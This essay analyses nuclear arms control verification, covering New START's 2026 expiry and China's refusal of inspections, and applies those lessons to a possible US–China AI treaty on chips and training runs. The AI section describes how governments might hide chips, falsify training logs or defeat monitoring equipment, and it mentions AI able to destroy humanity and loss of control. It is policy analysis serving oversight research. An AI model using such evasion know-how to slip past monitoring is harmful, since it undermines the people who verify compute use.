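| Deployed warheads | 1,549 | 1,550 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 540 | 700 |
| All launchers and bombers | 759 | 800 |

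Russia was well below the limits on missiles and bombers, which satellites could count, but its warhead total, which satellites could not verify, was only one below the limit. The United States had therefore lost its checks on the limit that Russia was most likely to exceed.

### Why the uncertainty grew

An inspection or declaration shows the state of the force on one day. Its figures become less reliable as crews replace missiles, change their warhead loads and take submarines in for repair.

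Russia's declared warhead total had often changed by large amounts. It rose by 121 between March and September 2020, and by 75 between March and September 2022. If the total typically changes by about 100 every six months, up or down at random, an analyst who relied only on the last declaration would typically be wrong by about 100 warheads after six months. Because random changes partly cancel out, the error grows with the square root of the number of six-month periods. By February 2026, seven periods after Russia's last declaration, it would be about 265.

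This is only a rough guide. Some changes are temporary, as when a submarine returns from repair, and satellites and other intelligence would narrow the range. Russia's missiles can also carry only a limited number of warheads. In 2023 Korda estimated that they carried about 1,474 and could carry about 2,029, so Russia could have added about 555 without building more missiles.

Notifications had kept the error in the American count of deployed Russian warheads small between declarations. If a submarine went into long-term repair and the crew unloaded its missiles, Russia had to report that those missiles were no longer deployed, and American analysts could subtract their warheads from the total. After February 2023, a satellite might still have shown the submarine in the yard, but the analysts had to work out what had happened to its missiles without a Russian report.

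From 2020 to 2022, the United States had up-to-date Russian figures but could not inspect missiles to check them, so Russia would have run much less risk of being caught if it had reported a false figure. American inspectors also never counted the warheads on any missile that Russia deployed after March 2020.

The State Department acknowledged that resuming all these checks would not have removed every doubt about the exact number in 2024, but it still considered them uniquely valuable for judging compliance.

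### The offer to keep the limits

In June 2023 Sullivan offered Russia talks without preconditions on what should follow New START. He wanted to keep arms control separate from the war in Ukraine. Russia rejected the proposal that December, and in January 2024 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said he saw no basis for discussing strategic stability while the United States was waging a "hybrid war".

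The Russian position softened after Trump returned to office. On 22 September 2025 Putin said Russia would keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. His offer did not include a return to inspections or data exchange.

Trump at first called Russia's proposal to extend New START's limits a good idea. By January 2026 he was saying, "If it expires, it expires", according to a brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. On 4 February the Russian Foreign Ministry confirmed that it had received no formal reply (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The treaty expired the next day. Trump wrote that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one.

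The news site Axios reported the same day that American and Russian representatives, meeting in Abu Dhabi, had discussed observing the limits informally for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. Later that month Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement", according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*.

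On 11 February Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Neither government had promised the other anything, so either could stop observing the limits without breaking an agreement.

The promise not to interfere with satellites or hide weapons from them, first made in 1972, also ended with the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) mentions a political commitment not to interfere as one possible replacement. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* points out that the Senate's requirement for annual compliance reports lapsed too. The public thereby lost its main official account of what the United States knew.

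### Talks since February 2026

The two governments disagreed about what a new treaty should cover. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said on 6 February that it should cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones that New START had left out, and that arms control also had to address China's growing stockpile. Russia wanted Britain and France to take part in any treaty that included China. DiNanno also said that the United States could deploy warheads it held in reserve if the president ordered it. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the end of New START on Washington's readiness to use this reserve, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026).

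On 28 September Peskov said that talks should have started "yesterday" because they would be long and technical (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). At a summit on 19 November, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). In December there were still no negotiations in any format, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

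### Were limits without inspections worth keeping?

Some American critics saw little value left in the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that supports a strong nuclear force, called New START a failed agreement and argued that helping to defeat Russia in Ukraine would do more for American security than trying to sustain the treaty. In a January 2026 letter, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) complained that Russia had repeatedly violated the treaty while the United States remained constrained by it.

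The critics' concern about warheads was reasonable. Russia could probably add a few dozen without the United States noticing, whereas a congressional hearing or the press might well reveal a similar American increase. Equal limits without inspections therefore disadvantage the more open country.

Even without inspections, satellites could count launchers, and the State Department remained confident that it would have noticed a large build-up. Loading hundreds of extra warheads would presumably involve many convoys and open silos over several months. Korda estimated that both countries' deployed forces could roughly double if each loaded as many warheads as its missiles and bombers could carry. An uninspected limit that discouraged such a build-up was worth having, even if it could not stop Russia from adding 20 warheads.

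Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, warned the Senate in February 2026 that Russia could pull ahead if the United States ignored Putin's offer and began to add warheads. Accepting the offer for a year would have been a small sacrifice for the United States, since it would have needed months to load many more warheads onto its missiles anyway. But it would have had to delay any increase aimed at China, a drawback for those who thought the American force was already too small.

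In 2012 the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence judged that even a Russian force far above New START's limits would have little effect on America's ability to retaliate, because American submarines at sea would survive. This supports both sides of the argument. If the assessment was right, the United States could tolerate some doubt about Russian numbers but also had less need to limit them.

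The limits may have been more useful for planning. Both countries had designed their new missiles and submarines assuming that the other would stay within the limits, and Korda expected each to plan for the worst once the limits were gone. Some of this worst-case planning had started while the treaty was still in force. In early 2023 the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that American military planners should assume Russia was breaking the limits or soon would be.

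According to DeCamp, there was no sign by late September 2026 that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers since the treaty expired. This is fairly good evidence that neither country deployed extra launchers, but much weaker evidence that they deployed no extra warheads.

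## China's refusal of data exchange and inspection

The United States wants the next nuclear treaty to limit China as well as Russia. But China has never declared how many nuclear weapons it has or where it keeps them, and no foreign inspector has counted them. The government explained its position in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the State Council Information Office's first white paper on arms control in 20 years.

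### Beijing's case

China's simplest argument is that its arsenal is much smaller. Russia and the United States have several thousand warheads each and China has more than 600, according to Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons at meeting* (2026). In the white paper, the government promises to keep its forces at the minimum its security requires and asks the countries with the largest arsenals to first make "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable and legally binding. The other nuclear states would join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The government does not define either phrase, so Washington cannot tell how far it would have to cut before China agreed to negotiate.

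China also argues that each country should decide for itself what to disclose, and that openness about intentions is currently more useful than openness about weapons. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, which the white paper calls "the most practical measure of transparency". In January 1994 China sent the other four nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty a draft treaty under which all five would renounce first use. As evidence of restraint, the government points out that it has conducted fewer nuclear tests than any of those four.

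This position is coherent. The United States counted Soviet missiles partly because it feared a first strike that could destroy most of its own. A few hundred Chinese warheads could not do that, because many American warheads are at sea. The United States therefore does not need an exact Chinese count to be safe from such an attack.

A small force also has to stay hidden to survive. China's no-first-use policy makes survival essential, because a country that waits to be attacked can retaliate only with the weapons it has left. The nuclear section of the white paper lists survivability among the things China is improving, though it does not explicitly link survival to staying hidden.

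### What a declared location costs

Suppose an attacker can spare 1,000 warheads, aims two at each missile site and destroys nine in ten of the sites it attacks. It can attack 500 sites and destroy 450. One country has 200 missiles and another has 2,000, each at its own site.

| Missiles that survive | Country with 200 | Country with 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows half the sites | 110 | 1,550 |
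| Owner has declared every site | 20 | 1,550 |

With the declaration, the small country loses 90 of the 110 missiles that would otherwise have survived the attack. The large country loses no additional missiles, because the attacker runs out of warheads before it runs out of known targets.

Missile defences make the small country's position worse. If the attacker could shoot down 20 missiles, the small country would have no retaliation left. This helps explain why the white paper objects so strongly to Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system.

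Knowing the total number of missiles helps an attacker even without their locations. One that has found 190 missiles and knows there are 200 can expect about ten to escape a strike, but if it did not know the total, it could not rule out another hundred hidden missiles.

START I reduced this problem by allowing the parties to disperse their mobile missiles in a crisis. Dispersal works if the owner has enough warning, but a surprise attack could catch most of the missiles at their bases, and a small force has few to spare.

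The argument for secrecy weakens as the force grows. With 600 missiles at declared sites, 150 would survive the same attack. China probably has fewer missiles than that, since the figure of more than 600 refers to warheads, but its missile force is growing toward that size.

### The American reply

The growth of the Chinese force is the main American objection. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite images found three fields of new missile silos in northern China, with about 300 silos in all. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) criticises the white paper for revealing little about the reasons for the build-up. The word "minimum" also sets no fixed limit. If it means whatever would survive an American attack and penetrate American defences, the minimum rises whenever American offensive forces or defences improve.

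Inspectors cannot verify a promise not to strike first, because a new leader could abandon it in a day without moving a missile. The promise may well be sincere, but military planners usually prepare for what the other side could do.

Secrecy about its silos can protect China but also alarm the United States. Satellites can see the silos, but China can hide whether they contain missiles. Suppose only 100 of the 300 silos hold missiles. An attacker that does not know which ones has to target all 300, which at two warheads per silo takes 600 warheads instead of 200. But an American planner who has to allow for every silo being full, with perhaps three warheads on each missile, will prepare for 900 warheads when there may be only 100, one on each missile.

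Secrecy had caused similar doubts about the SS-20. If the United States loaded reserve warheads onto its missiles in response to a Chinese force that may not exist, China would have a reason to build more.

I think Beijing has a strong case against declaring locations and a weaker one against declaring totals. A Chinese declaration like the SALT II data base would narrow the American estimates without identifying any targets. However, the Soviet Union already had more delivery vehicles than the United States when it disclosed its totals, while China would be disclosing its totals with far fewer.

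### From the 2020 demand to the Shenzhen summit

In 2020 the first Trump administration demanded that China join its arms control talks with Russia. Reuters reports that China refused and has since consistently rejected a three-way treaty because its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

Under Biden, American and Chinese officials met only once to discuss nuclear arms control, in November 2023, and China chose not to follow up. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that China broke off the talks on reducing nuclear risks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. If Taiwan was the real reason, China was using the talks as leverage, much as Russia had used New START over Ukraine. Taiwan may also have been an excuse to leave talks that China had never much wanted.

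The United States tried again in early 2026. Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said on 29 April that Washington had given Russia and China "detailed proposals" for first steps on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Diplomats told Davenport that they could not confirm that anyone had delivered a written proposal.

Trump visited Beijing two weeks later and said he had discussed "denuclearization" with President Xi Jinping and received "a very positive response". The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit. Trump also said he was holding back an arms sale to Taiwan worth at least $12 billion as a "negotiating chip", but did not say what he wanted in return.

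On 19 November 2026 Xi hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen, at the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their four-point statement. In the last point's two sentences on nuclear weapons, the leaders repeat that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, and they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration sets no limits on weapons, provides for no verification and gives no start date for the dialogue.

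In 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so endorsing it is weak evidence of how any of them will behave.

Xi called for the world to destroy all nuclear weapons "over time" and for China, Russia and the United States to set up ways of communicating in a crisis, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that he did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will engage in arms control with them.

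It is hard to know how much this omission means. Chinese leaders' statements are carefully drafted, and leaving out the condition gave Xi more room to negotiate. But he did not withdraw it, and the government had restated it in the white paper only a year earlier. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, it asked whether he would cut the American arsenal by 2,000. If Trump's account is right, China still wants American cuts but has at least named a figure.

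### Where China has accepted inspectors

China does not object to foreign inspectors in principle. According to its State Council Information Office, China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. The total averages about 25 a year since the convention took effect in 1997, more than New START allowed each side to conduct. China also supports a verified ban on producing nuclear material for bombs and a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention.

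The chemical convention bans a whole class of weapons for every member. An inspector who visits a Chinese chemical plant may learn commercial secrets, but if China is complying, it has no secret arsenal for the visit to endanger.

The agreements on China's northern and western borders are closer to arms control between rivals. Chinese and Soviet troops fought there in the late 1960s, and the two governments began talks on reducing their forces in November 1989. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan continued the talks as one party, with China as the other.

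They signed the first agreement in Shanghai in April 1996. Under the text that Qin, Arystanbekova and colleagues (1996) sent to the United Nations, each side gives the other a yearly count of its troops and main types of weapons within 100 kilometres of the border. Neither may show the data to anyone else without consent, even after the agreement ends. If one side has doubts about an activity, the other must answer its questions within seven days but may decide whether to allow a visit.

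A second agreement, signed in Moscow in April 1997, added force limits and a right to inspect. FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas* lists a limit of 3,900 tanks for each side. The treaty text in zakonpravo.kz's *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan* limits each side to 130,400 troops, not counting border guards. It also appears to exempt sensitive areas around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok from inspection.

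The two sides still carry out inspections, eight a year in total, according to China Military Online's *China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan co-organize first round of border disarmament compliance* (2026). *中哈吉俄塔共同组织年度首轮边境裁军履约视察* (Du and Chu, 2026), a report for the Chinese army's newspaper, describes the first round of 2026. A nine-person team led by a Russian lieutenant colonel spent three days with a Chinese patrol boat unit, which briefed the team on its location, barracks and personnel and then showed it the equipment stores. The team signed a report, and a Chinese team of the same size then crossed into Russia to inspect an air-defence missile brigade at Birobidzhan.

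This is much the same procedure Americans and Russians used at missile bases, but with different weapons. Russian experts quoted in Business Standard's *Russia,China,Central Asian States Sign Border Pact* (1997) said the 1997 agreement would not affect strategic missile forces, long-range aviation or the navy.

Two differences probably matter most. Russia could not disarm China by learning where a Chinese tank regiment is based, because the regiment's value does not depend on staying hidden. The ceilings were also equal, and an equal nuclear ceiling would be much harder to agree on. If all three countries accepted New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could more than double its arsenal. If they accepted a limit near China's present level, the United States and Russia would have to give up most of their arsenals.

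Distrust of the United States may not fully explain China's refusal, since China also left its strategic missiles out of its border agreement with Russia. This evidence is inconclusive, because Russia may also have wanted to exclude its own missiles.

Distrust explains more of China's position on missile launch notices. China has an agreement with Russia to exchange them, but the white paper lists no such agreement with the United States. China did voluntarily warn "relevant countries" before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. A launch notice reveals almost nothing about how many missiles a country has or where it hides them, so China could sign a similar agreement with the United States without weakening its deterrent. Such an agreement would be an easy early test of the dialogue promised at Shenzhen.

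## What the record offers to a bilateral AI agreement

Several researchers have used these treaties as a model for verifying an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). They usually have the United States and China in mind, because those two countries lead AI development.

Most of the proposals concern computer chips. Companies create an AI *model* by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, a process called *training*. The finished model is a file of numbers called its *weights*. Chips are easier to track than files or ideas because they are expensive, few factories can make them, and a large building full of them is hard to hide.

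Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) made an early and detailed case for comparing AI treaties with nuclear ones. The strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty had no known major failures, and Baker thought that AI verification could become no harder than what governments had already managed. Engineers would first need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need a limited system that they could expand quickly when politics allowed.

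Baker counted failures to detect serious violations. New START did well by that measure, but Russia refused to allow United States inspections. An AI agreement with perfect detection equipment could also fail if one party refused inspections.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They thought inspectors could start counting chips at once, but that most of the technical methods needed years of research. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, sorted the methods into six layers: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expected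 that a determined government could get around the first three until engineers had substantially improved them.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, borrows most extensively from the arms control record. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They cite a precedent for almost every article, but acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can accept a measure, not that it will work.

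| | START I | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of data | Every six months | Every 90 days |
| Notice of a move | Spare missile: within 48 hours after arrival | Chips: 14 days before, and the move needs approval |
| Factories | Resident monitors at the gates of missile plants | Monitoring of chips from fabrication to installation |
| Checks on use or loading | Ten warhead inspections a year | Continuous monitoring on site, possibly with reruns of declared work |
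| Test data | Tapes from nearly all flight tests | Code and data for each training run above 10²² operations |
| Undeclared sites | No access | Up to 20 inspections a year in each country |
| Questions about compliance | Commission meets at either side's request | First reply within 36 hours, explanation within five days |

### Declared clusters and chip serial numbers

The draft's agreed data base would list every group of linked chips more powerful than 16 H100 chips from the American company Nvidia, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to move all such groups into declared buildings.

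Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 of these chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The register would also have to include chips sold before the agreement, much as START I's data had to include mobile missiles that left Votkinsk before the American monitors arrived. Scher and colleagues propose tracing these earlier chips through sales records, interviews with technicians and police investigations. These methods should work against a company hiding chips from its government, but much less well if the government is helping.

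Governments might also hesitate to disclose where their data centres are. Baker considers this manageable because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. China has never done so, because a small nuclear force survives by staying hidden. An ordinary data centre does not depend on secrecy like this. But the draft treaty permits sabotage and even military strikes, as a last resort, against a country that is building superintelligence, and one stated advantage of concentrating chips is that they are easier to disable. The register would then also be a list of targets, and China could object to it for the same reason it has not disclosed its nuclear bases.

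Serial numbers would transfer more easily to an AI agreement. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield proposes a registry of advanced chips with random audits. One data centre may hold more chips than either country had missiles, but inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose an operator has secretly removed 1,000 of 100,000 declared chips. An inspector who looks for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing. If the operator has removed only 20 chips, the chance is about 6 percent.

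A small theft of chips matters less because a banned training run on them would be slow. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to complete one. At the same efficiency, 20 chips would take more than a year and a half, and 1,000 would take 12 days. Harold Brown's argument for "adequate" verification therefore works quite well for small thefts, as long as nobody can combine the chips from many of them.

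However, a serial number does not show how a chip is being used. An undeclared SS-25 was a violation wherever it was, but a declared chip in a declared building may be used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model, and it looks the same in both cases.

### Notice of training runs

Notice of a chip shipment could work much like START I's notices of missile moves, since inspectors could watch the crates leave and arrive.

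Training runs are different because an unannounced run may leave no visible sign. It uses a lot of electricity, but so does permitted work on the same chips. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would struggle to distinguish the two by power use alone if a government were trying to deceive them. Analysts might therefore never learn that a notice was missing.

The draft treaty also goes well beyond notice by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre to approve any run above 10²² operations in writing before it starts. Russia had to tell the United States about a new missile but never needed permission to build one.

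### Watching factories and data centres

Chip production seems well suited to something like the portal monitoring at Votkinsk. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Belfield points out that each type of equipment on one international list of controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

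Most of these companies are outside both the United States and China. A US–Chinese agreement would not by itself give inspectors access to a factory in Taiwan, just as an American promise to admit Soviet inspectors did not give them access to a base in Britain. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing arrangement, in which Taiwan accepts inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Beijing, which claims Taiwan, would have to accept this too. Inspectors would also need access to China's own growing chip industry.

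The comparison is weaker at the data centre. The Soviet Union could keep its manufacturing secrets at Votkinsk because the Americans stayed outside and the missiles had to come out through the gate. A finished AI model can leave a data centre through a cable or run inside it. Monitors outside could measure electricity, heat and network traffic, but according to the draft these would provide only "some clues". Inspectors or their instruments would have to go in, so the host would lose the protection that made portal monitoring acceptable.

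One proposal would instead change how the data center is built. Engineers could connect chips closely in groups of, say, 128, but allow very little data to flow between groups. The data center could still run a finished text model for customers, but the groups could not exchange enough data to train a large new one together. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising. Like START I's rule that a mobile missile base could have only enough shelters for its declared launchers, it would let inspectors check the physical layout without knowing everything that happens inside.

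### Rerunning a sample of the work

At a New START inspection, the host declared the number of warheads on every missile at the base before the inspectors chose one to check. The AI counterpart is a log of what every chip has done. The verifying side picks entries at random, reruns the work and compares the results. The operator also has to account for all of the chips' time, to show that none was left for a hidden run.

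These accounts would have to be very accurate. If 16 H100s need two years for a banned run, 10,000 need about 28 hours, or 0.3 percent of a year. If a data centre of that size accounted for 99 percent of its chips' time over a year, the remaining 1 percent would still be enough for three banned runs.

Random checks could catch false log entries. If 0.3 percent of the entries are false and the verifier reruns 1,000 chosen at random, it has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false entry. New START inspectors could check only ten missiles a year, so inspectors under an AI agreement might do better.

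This assumes that a rerun exposes a false entry. An inspector who saw four covered cones on a missile declared to carry three had found a discrepancy, but a small mismatch between two runs of the same AI program does not prove that an entry is false, because honest runs can produce slightly different results. A matching result may not prove that an entry is true either. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to pass a partial rerun as an unsolved problem.

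Reruns also require the model, its code and its data, the things the host most wants to protect. New START solved a similar problem with covers that hid the shape of reentry vehicles but still let inspectors count them. For AI, both governments would need a data centre that each trusted not to leak its secrets to the other, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Even a perfect count of operations would not show whether a model was dangerous. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that nuclear verification relied on physical measurements that experts could check against objective standards. They see no comparable way to tell in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but chose to limit operations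 because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. SALT's limit on launchers was a similar compromise.

### Training logs as telemetry

Scher and colleagues cite START I's telemetry exchange as a precedent for sharing records of how chips are used and for testing finished models. But a missile broadcast its measurements as it flew, so the other side could record at least part of the signal and compare it with the tape it later received. A training log stays inside the building until the operator hands it over, so the other side has no record of its own to compare it with. The interception devices that Baker and colleagues propose could supply one, if each government were satisfied that the other had not tampered with them.

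Training records would also reveal more than telemetry did. Telemetry helped analysts work out what a missile could do, but not how to build one. A rival with enough chips could probably repeat a training run if it had the complete code and data. The draft treaty therefore bars inspectors from taking data out of the building, although they could still remember useful ideas they saw there.

### A commission with more power

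START I's commission took more than 12 years to settle the dispute over the SS-25's warhead cover. The parties to an AI agreement could hardly wait that long. The draft treaty gives a government five days to explain a suspicious activity. If waiting would be dangerous, it also lets the head of a permanent technical body change the limits immediately for up to 30 days.

This body would have much more authority than any of the nuclear commissions, which mostly dealt with procedures, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions. The council that approves inspections of undeclared sites would initially consist of the same two governments and would act only by consensus. On paper, the right to inspect undeclared sites goes further than anything in START I. But as I read the text, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could each block inspections on their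 own territory.

### Copies, trade secrets and private owners

The biggest difference between AI models and missiles is probably that models can be copied. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so it doesn't create a gap in the data base the way stealing a missile does. American inspectors could watch the Soviets blow up an SS-20 and subtract it from the total. If China deleted a model in front of American inspectors, they could not know whether another copy existed.

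This is the main reason to count chips instead of models, but it means an agreement can do little about existing models. Scher and colleagues estimated that by mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft only limits further training of these models and does not try to recall them.

Copying also makes it more important to protect commercial secrets. A Soviet inspector at a missile base might have learned something useful about a Pershing, but an inspector who stole a model's weights would have the model itself. The nuclear record offers some reassurance, as Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency disclosing confidential information from its inspections since 1970. But the agency was reporting on itself, and the secrets of a power plant were probably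 less tempting than the weights of a leading AI model.

Private ownership seems an easier problem. Governments owned the missiles, but companies own most of the chips, so each government would need laws to make its companies admit inspectors. The United States passed such a law for chemical plants in 1998, and China has accepted hundreds of chemical weapons inspections at civilian sites. AI companies have more money and influence than the owners of most chemical plants, so they could resist harder.

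Two American AI companies have voluntarily started to let in outsiders. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that outside evaluators would work inside the company, and OpenAI announced the same in November.

The American inspectors at Votkinsk had to stay outside the plant, but a treaty gave them the right to be there. AI evaluators depend on the companies' consent, and they do not work for a foreign government. Beijing would probably not accept their findings about an American company, but their work could show how much access a company can tolerate.

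### Can verification grow step by step?

According to Baker, the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA started with research reactors and later covered all declared nuclear facilities. It gained wider powers to look for secret facilities after the 1991 discovery that Iraq had nearly built a bomb despite inspections. Belfield sketches a similar path for AI within each country. Companies would first give notice of large training runs, then auditors would receive reports on how data centres were used, and eventually inspectors would visit.

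The missile treaties support this model in two ways. Each layer made the next easier to check. For example, the declared figures made the work of the first inspectors at Rechitsa easier. The work also trained people. New START did not need another round of baseline inspections because the Americans already knew the Russian bases.

Verification expanded abruptly. For most of the 15 years between SALT I and the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union refused any inspection on its territory. Then, about 15 months after agreeing to a few visits to military exercises, it agreed to let American inspectors live at a missile plant. This happened because Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. The SALT II data exchange, which gave totals in ten categories, had little to do with it.

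A defender of gradual growth can reply that preparation still mattered once the politics changed. The Pentagon could set up an inspection agency in a few months because it already had attachés and Russian linguists. It had no X-ray machine for Votkinsk, and the resulting delay was followed by the standoff of 1990. I find this reply convincing, but it changes the purpose of the early steps, which should produce trained people and working equipment even if they do not produce trust. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for tests in which experts try to defeat the equipment.

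They also note that a shock can make rivals cooperate quickly, and give the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as an example. The following year, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which countries could monitor from a distance. American inspectors did not reach a Soviet missile base until 1988. A crisis may therefore lead quickly to an agreement, but probably one that existing tools can verify.

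The later history of the treaties is a more serious problem for the step-by-step model. New START's lighter regime was partly a sign of success, since years of counting at Votkinsk had eased the fear of a hidden stockpile. AI inspectors could not relax in the same way, because owners replace their chips every few years and an old count soon goes out of date. Success also does not explain the losses after 2020, when Russia could still end inspections by refusing one visit, even though the two countries had more than 30 years of experience with them.

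Scher and colleagues mention a remedy the missile treaties never had. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their permission. A country that withdrew from the agreement would then lose the use of its chips. But each government would also be giving its rival a way to shut down its data centres in a crisis. START I let both sides suspend inspections in a crisis because neither would accept extra vulnerability then, and I doubt governments would be more willing to accept it with AI.

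AI is also changing much faster than missiles did. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train when the agreement begins would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and a training run that the agreement once banned would no longer even require notice. The technical body could lower the limits, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller groups of chips.

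The draft therefore proposes restricting research into more efficient training as well. Such a restriction would be harder to verify than anything in the missile treaties, since a few people with ordinary computers might make an important discovery. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside research organisations. It also acknowledges that bringing chips under control in stages could give governments more time to hide some. An AI agreement might still begin with declarations, but it could not take 15 years to add inspections.

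### The talks in late 2026

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The closest precedent for the incident channel is the 1988 agreement on notices of missile launches, which also protect the country that sends them. A government that has lost control of an AI system might similarly want to tell its rival before the rival mistakes the result for an attack. But an AI incident, unlike a missile launch, may not be visible from outside, so a government could more easily keep quiet about it.

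The two leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This could confuse later negotiations. Scher and colleagues use "superintelligence" only for a system powerful enough to destroy humanity, so a ban on it would leave most AI alone, but in the leaders' usage the same ban would cover all AI. SALT I caused similar trouble over the SS-19 by leaving the word "heavy" undefined.

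On 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump's position does not rule out a bilateral agreement like SALT or New START. But a bilateral limit on AI training would still require the United States to regulate its own AI companies.
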